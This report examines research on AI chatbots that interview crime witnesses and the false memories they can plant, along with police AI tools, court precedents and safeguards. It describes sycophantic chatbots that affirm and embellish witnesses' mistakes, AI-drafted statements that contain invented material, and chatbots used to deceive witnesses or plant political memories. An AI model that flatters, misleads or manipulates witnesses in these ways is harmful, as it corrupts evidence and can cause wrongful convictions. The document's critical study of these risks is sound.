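To test whether suggestion does more damage when it comes from an LLM than from a person, researchers would need at least four groups of witnesses to the same event. A person would interview two of the groups and an LLM the other two, and each kind of interviewer would be neutral with one group and suggestive with the other. If suggestion from the LLM did more damage, the difference in false memories between neutral and suggestive interviews would be larger in the LLM groups. No published experiment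 appears to have used this design, and no outside researchers appear to have repeated the robbery study.

*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) is the closest to the MIT study. It compared LLMs with human interviewers in two experiments with children after a staged event. In the first, either an LLM or a human supplied the opening questions meant to put the child at ease, and every child then got the same questions about the event. Children talked more in response to the LLM's opening questions and later remembered the event more accurately. In the second, the opening was the same for every child, and either the LLM or a trained human chose the questions about the event. The LLM asked fewer questions and used fewer of the open-ended prompts that experts recommend. Each of its questions drew out more correct details on average, but also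 led to more errors about central parts of the event. In both experiments, it made no significant difference whether a human or an on-screen avatar asked the questions.

In the second experiment, the LLM's questions led to more errors about central details, even though the aim was to interview children well. The way it phrased its questions was probably the problem, and better instructions might improve this. The researchers recommend combining LLMs with human interviewers and advise against letting LLMs run interviews alone.

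Rebecca Milne of the University of Portsmouth and Brandon May of the Florida Institute of Technology are studying feedback more directly. *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, published in mid-2026, describes their ongoing research on sycophantic AI systems, which validate and elaborate on a witness's account instead of just receiving it. They report that such systems can make recall significantly less accurate and increase errors, but they give no sample size, design or figures. Their work could isolate the effect of feedback if it compares a validating AI with one that asks the same questions without giving feedback. The robbery study could not separate this effect from the other things its chatbot did. Showing whether any of the harm is specific to AI would also require human interviewers who give the same feedback.

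## What the findings mean for police interviews, courts and deliberate manipulation

No police force appears to let an LLM conduct full witness interviews, as the chatbot did in Chan and colleagues' study. A few forces use AI to take crime reports from the public, and hundreds use it to write up what officers and witnesses said.

### What police use AI for

The closest thing to a chatbot interview is Citizen Assist, an English pilot scheme that lets residents report some non-emergency crimes in conversation with an AI (Elworthy, 2026, *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*). Even if nobody calls the conversation an interview, someone who reports a theft this way may be describing it for the first time.

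Other police chatbots do less. Two English forces began a trial of one called Bobbi in November 2025, but it only answers common questions, and people cannot use it to report a crime, according to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025). In Chatham-Kent, Ontario, callers to the non-emergency line answer a few simple questions and then get a link to the right form, according to 99.1 FM CKXS's *CK Police Utilizing AI For Reporting Non-Emergency Incidents* (2026). Peluso's *A Clearer Picture* (2026) describes a LexisNexis product that goes further and guides civilians through making a report, with photos and video.

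Some tools help a human questioner instead. In the NPCC's *Transforming public contact in policing* (2025), Chief Constable Simon Megicks describes a pilot at Humberside Police in which AI listens to calls and searches police databases while a call handler talks to the caller. In Hertfordshire, a tool called ADA turns recorded video conversations between officers and victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird evaluated its first version. According to The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, the AI's statements were harder to read than the average officer's, and some contained invented material.

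In the United States the main tool is Draft One, which drafts an officer's report from body-camera audio. Its maker, Axon, puts its use at roughly 600 departments and 600,000 reports, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Writes the Police Report* (2026). Some of its mistakes are easy to catch, as when an AI-written report in Utah described an officer turning into a frog (Techdirt, *police reports* archive). A wrong jacket color would be much harder to notice. In November 2026 the county attorney's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, warned police agencies about using AI in written narratives and about disclosing it (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

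Drafting tools may be relevant to false memories even though they don't question witnesses, because witnesses in England and Wales usually sign their statements and reread them before giving evidence. Sim, Eiger and Kohno's experiment with misleading summaries suggests that a wrong detail in a statement could change what a witness later reports, particularly if the witness reads the statement just before testifying.

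### Whether a chatbot should ask the questions

The British government wants the police to use more AI. In 2025, Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts proposed that they use it in investigative interviewing, according to Milne and May. In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with about 50 staff and £75 million over three years, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time*.

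The centre's first priorities do not include interviewing. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists transcribing witness statements as a promising use but does not mention chatbots that question witnesses. PoliceAI will test tools and publish a register of those in use and their risks. Each force's chief officer, not PoliceAI, will still judge whether using a tool is ethical.

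In an interview with The Law Society, Julia Shaw, a memory researcher who co-founded the reporting chatbot Spot, argues for using chatbots to interview witnesses. The cognitive interview follows a script, and Shaw says people are bad at following scripts because they interpret them and add their own personality. A chatbot asks everyone the same questions without seeing what they look like. Shaw also warns that a very nice interviewer can lead people to make up details because they want to help. This is a good reason to use a neutral chatbot rather than one that praises witnesses, as the chatbot in the robbery study did.

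Shaw reports that Spot helped people remember about 40% more details than human interviewers did, but gives no figures for accuracy and has a commercial interest in the product. Dando and Adam found no significant advantage of this kind for ChatCharlie. Their experiment supports using a chatbot for its speed, because the benefit came from giving an account within minutes, and a police force may not have an officer free that soon.

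Milne and May accept that chatbots could save time, and that AI could play a witness in training or prompt officers to ask open questions. They argue that police should hold AI to the scientific standards developed over decades for human interviews. They note that nobody knows how AI affects children, trauma survivors or people with cognitive disabilities, or whether errors compound as an account passes through several AI tools. Investigators also tend to defer to confident, well-formatted output. Some harm, such as an effect on how jurors reason, would show up only in court, long after the interviews.

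A chatbot might fall short of the official guidance and still do better than many real officers. John Baldwin's 1992 study of more than 600 interviews with suspects in England and Wales found that officers routinely looked for confirmation of what they already assumed, and Milne and Colin Clarke found serious deficits again in 2001. Waiting is also a disadvantage if it means getting no early account at all. These points support trials of short, scripted first accounts, like ChatCharlie's, much more than letting an LLM improvise a full interview.

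### Three ways to contaminate an account

**Someone tells the chatbot to mislead.** The robbery study tested this, and the evidence that it works is fairly strong, at least for one video and on the same day. Police would rarely do it openly, but an officer convinced of a theory could state it as fact in the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot would then put it to every witness. If five witnesses separately reported a tattoo that the chatbot had suggested, they would seem to corroborate one another. Milne and May describe the same danger when witnesses talk among themselves, though no experiment seems to have tested it with a shared chatbot.

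A chatbot might mislead a witness by mistake, for example by repeating an error from the case file or saying "you mentioned a knife" when the witness had not. A witness cannot tell an honest error from a lie, so the two should affect memory similarly. The survey group in the robbery study is useful evidence because false details doubled the number of false memories even without feedback.

How often a chatbot would make such mistakes is much less clear. The Hertfordshire evaluation and Sim and colleagues' audit found errors in text that AI systems wrote, but those systems were not interviewing anyone. The experiment with children provides more direct evidence. In it, an LLM that was meant to interview well drew out more errors about central details than trained humans did.

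**The witness talks to an ordinary chatbot first.** Someone who has just seen a robbery may describe it to a general-purpose chatbot before the police arrive, whatever the local force's policy on AI. The danger is that the chatbot will agree with the witness's own mistakes and embellish them. The robbery study provides little evidence on this because its chatbot followed a script of false details. Conversation alone is probably not enough to cause harm, judging by the honest chatbot in *Slip Through the Chat*. The risk depends on how readily ordinary chatbots endorse a witness's errors, and the only direct evidence on that is Milne and May's unpublished work on sycophantic systems.

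### What the law can do

Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for human questioners. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's guidance, *Achieving Best Evidence*, advises interviewers to start with a free account, then ask open questions, and use leading questions only as a last resort. Under the guidance, a question is leading if it implies the answer or assumes facts likely to be in dispute. All five misleading questions in the robbery study assumed such facts. Breaking the guidance does not automatically make an interview inadmissible, but a judge can exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair.

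US limits on leading questions apply mainly in the courtroom. Federal Rule of Evidence 611(c) generally stops lawyers from asking their own witnesses leading questions, but it does not cover earlier police interviews. Some courts have also examined those interviews. In *State v. Michaels* (1994), a case about suggestive interviews with nursery-school children, the New Jersey Supreme Court required a pretrial hearing when a defendant produces some evidence that such questioning shaped a child's account. The prosecution must then show that the account is still reliable enough to use.

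A witness's private conversation with a chatbot would be harder to challenge in court than one the police arranged. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that due process does not require judges to screen an eyewitness identification for reliability unless the police arranged the suggestive circumstances. If courts reasoned the same way about chatbots, a defendant could question the witness about the conversation in front of the jury but would have no constitutional right to an earlier hearing on whether the testimony was reliable.

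Hypnosis is the closest precedent for a technique that changes testimony. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), Vickie Rock faced a manslaughter charge for shooting her husband and could not remember the details. After two hypnosis sessions, she recalled that her finger had not been on the trigger and that the gun had gone off when he grabbed her arm. The trial judge allowed her to testify only about what she had told the hypnotist before the sessions.

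The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Arkansas could not exclude all of a defendant's testimony after hypnosis without considering whether it was reliable in that case. The majority accepted that hypnosis makes people suggestible, that they may invent details to fill gaps, and that they can become so confident in both true and false memories that cross-examination no longer works well. But Rock's account could be checked, because the hypnotist had taped the sessions and an expert had found that the gun could fire without anyone pulling the trigger.

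The ruling rested on a defendant's right to testify, and the Court expressed no view on other witnesses. Many states exclude what those witnesses remembered only after hypnosis but allow what they had put on record before it. Courts could treat chatbot interviews the same way, but an automatic ban would be hard to justify on present evidence. Even in the group that talked to the misleading chatbot, nearly two-thirds of answers about the false details did not count as false memories. A ban covering every witness who had discussed a crime with a chatbot could also exclude many people, whereas hypnosis is rare and easy to identify.

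The EU's AI Act might prohibit using a chatbot to deliberately mislead witnesses. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. Inventing police records is plainly deceptive, and a wrongful conviction is a significant harm. Misremembering a tattoo may not count as a "decision", although signing a statement about it could. A chatbot that repeated an honest mistake would probably fall outside the ban.

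The Act's list of high-risk police systems includes those that evaluate the reliability of evidence, but not those that only question witnesses. A chatbot that told people their answers were "in line with the evidence" could arguably count as high-risk, and its developers would then have to build in automatic logging and human oversight. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Some law-enforcement systems are exempt from this requirement, but not those the public uses to report crimes.

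No published judgment from 2025 or 2026 appears to concern a witness whose memory a chatbot had changed. A draft US rule of evidence, Rule 707, released for comment in August 2025, dealt with AI output that a party offers as evidence. It would not cover a witness's own testimony, even if an AI had influenced the witness's memory.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Removing feedback should reduce false memories, but misleading questions can still cause them. In the robbery study, the chatbot that gave no feedback still produced more than half of the generative chatbot's effect on the first day. Checking the questions therefore matters at least as much as removing feedback. A fixed list of open questions is easy to check in advance, while an LLM that writes its own follow-ups could introduce a false detail at any point.

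Memory research supports recording a witness's account before the witness talks to any AI. Cooke and Wheatcroft (2026) note in *Enhancing police interviews* that drawing out a memory can change it, which makes the first account critically important. The recording would let a court compare later versions with the first, as in hypnosis cases.

An early account might not protect the witness's memory. *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (Chan, Thomas and Bulevich, 2009) found that people who took a recall test straight after watching a television episode were more likely to report misinformation they heard later. An early account is therefore better as evidence of what the witness first remembered than as a defense against suggestion.

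Complete logs would let a court see every suggestion and how the witness responded. Shaw advises lawyers to ask first for a chronology of everyone the witness has talked to about the memory, because nobody can tell a false memory from a true one from the account alone. A police chatbot can store an exact record of its own conversations with the witness. But the log has to include the chatbot's instructions and any case information it received, or the court will not know which details came from the police. Private conversations are more difficult because witnesses may have deleted them, and demanding them from a victim is intrusive.

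Chan and colleagues recommend explicit warnings and interfaces that encourage critical thinking. Blank and Launay's meta-analysis suggests that warnings can help, even when they come after the misinformation. Labeling the interviewer as an AI is unlikely to work as a warning, since labels made no difference in Sim and colleagues' experiment. A useful warning would probably have to tell witnesses that the chatbot may have mentioned things that never happened, and ask them to report only what they saw.

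Instructions to witnesses also need testing. In an online experiment with 198 adults, Cooke and Wheatcroft found that participants aged 18 to 33 were less accurate in free recall and more prone to make up details after a verbal instruction meant to help them remember. They recommend building good rapport with witnesses and telling them more strongly not to invent anything.

### Planting memories on purpose

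People outside the police could use the same methods. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the robbery study's lead authors, told Flam that planting a memory may take less work than making a deepfake. A manipulator would only need to persuade people that they had once read a story on a real news site, rather than build a fake version of the site. "People don't usually question their own memory," Pataranutaporn said.

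Some evidence suggests that false memories created by AI could affect politics. Yildirim (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, describes a 2025 study in which both deepfakes and AI-written text gave people false memories of invented political scandals and reduced their intention to vote. The robbery study also provides evidence that a chatbot's replies can strengthen a suggestion, but its participants had no personal reason to care whether the robber had a tattoo. People might resist a false memory that damages a politician they support and more easily accept one about an opponent.

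Chan and colleagues also suggest a benign use for chatbots, which could induce positive false memories or reduce the impact of bad ones in people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They say this would need extensive ethical consideration, but not what the ethical problems are or how a treatment would work. Their experiment provides no evidence for such a treatment. They added small details to participants' memories of a video of a stranger's robbery, and did not test whether changing a memory relieved anyone's distress.

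The main ethical objection concerns consent. A therapist who explains that a memory will be false may prevent the patient from believing it, and one who doesn't explain deceives a vulnerable person about their own life. The false memory could also affect decisions the therapist never considered, such as whether to trust a relative who had been violent. Therapists already have a more honest method, imagery rescripting, in which patients knowingly imagine a traumatic event going differently.

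Many people with PTSD are victims of crime and may have to testify about the event whose memory a therapist would want to alter. A treatment that changed the memory could destroy the evidence against the person who hurt them.
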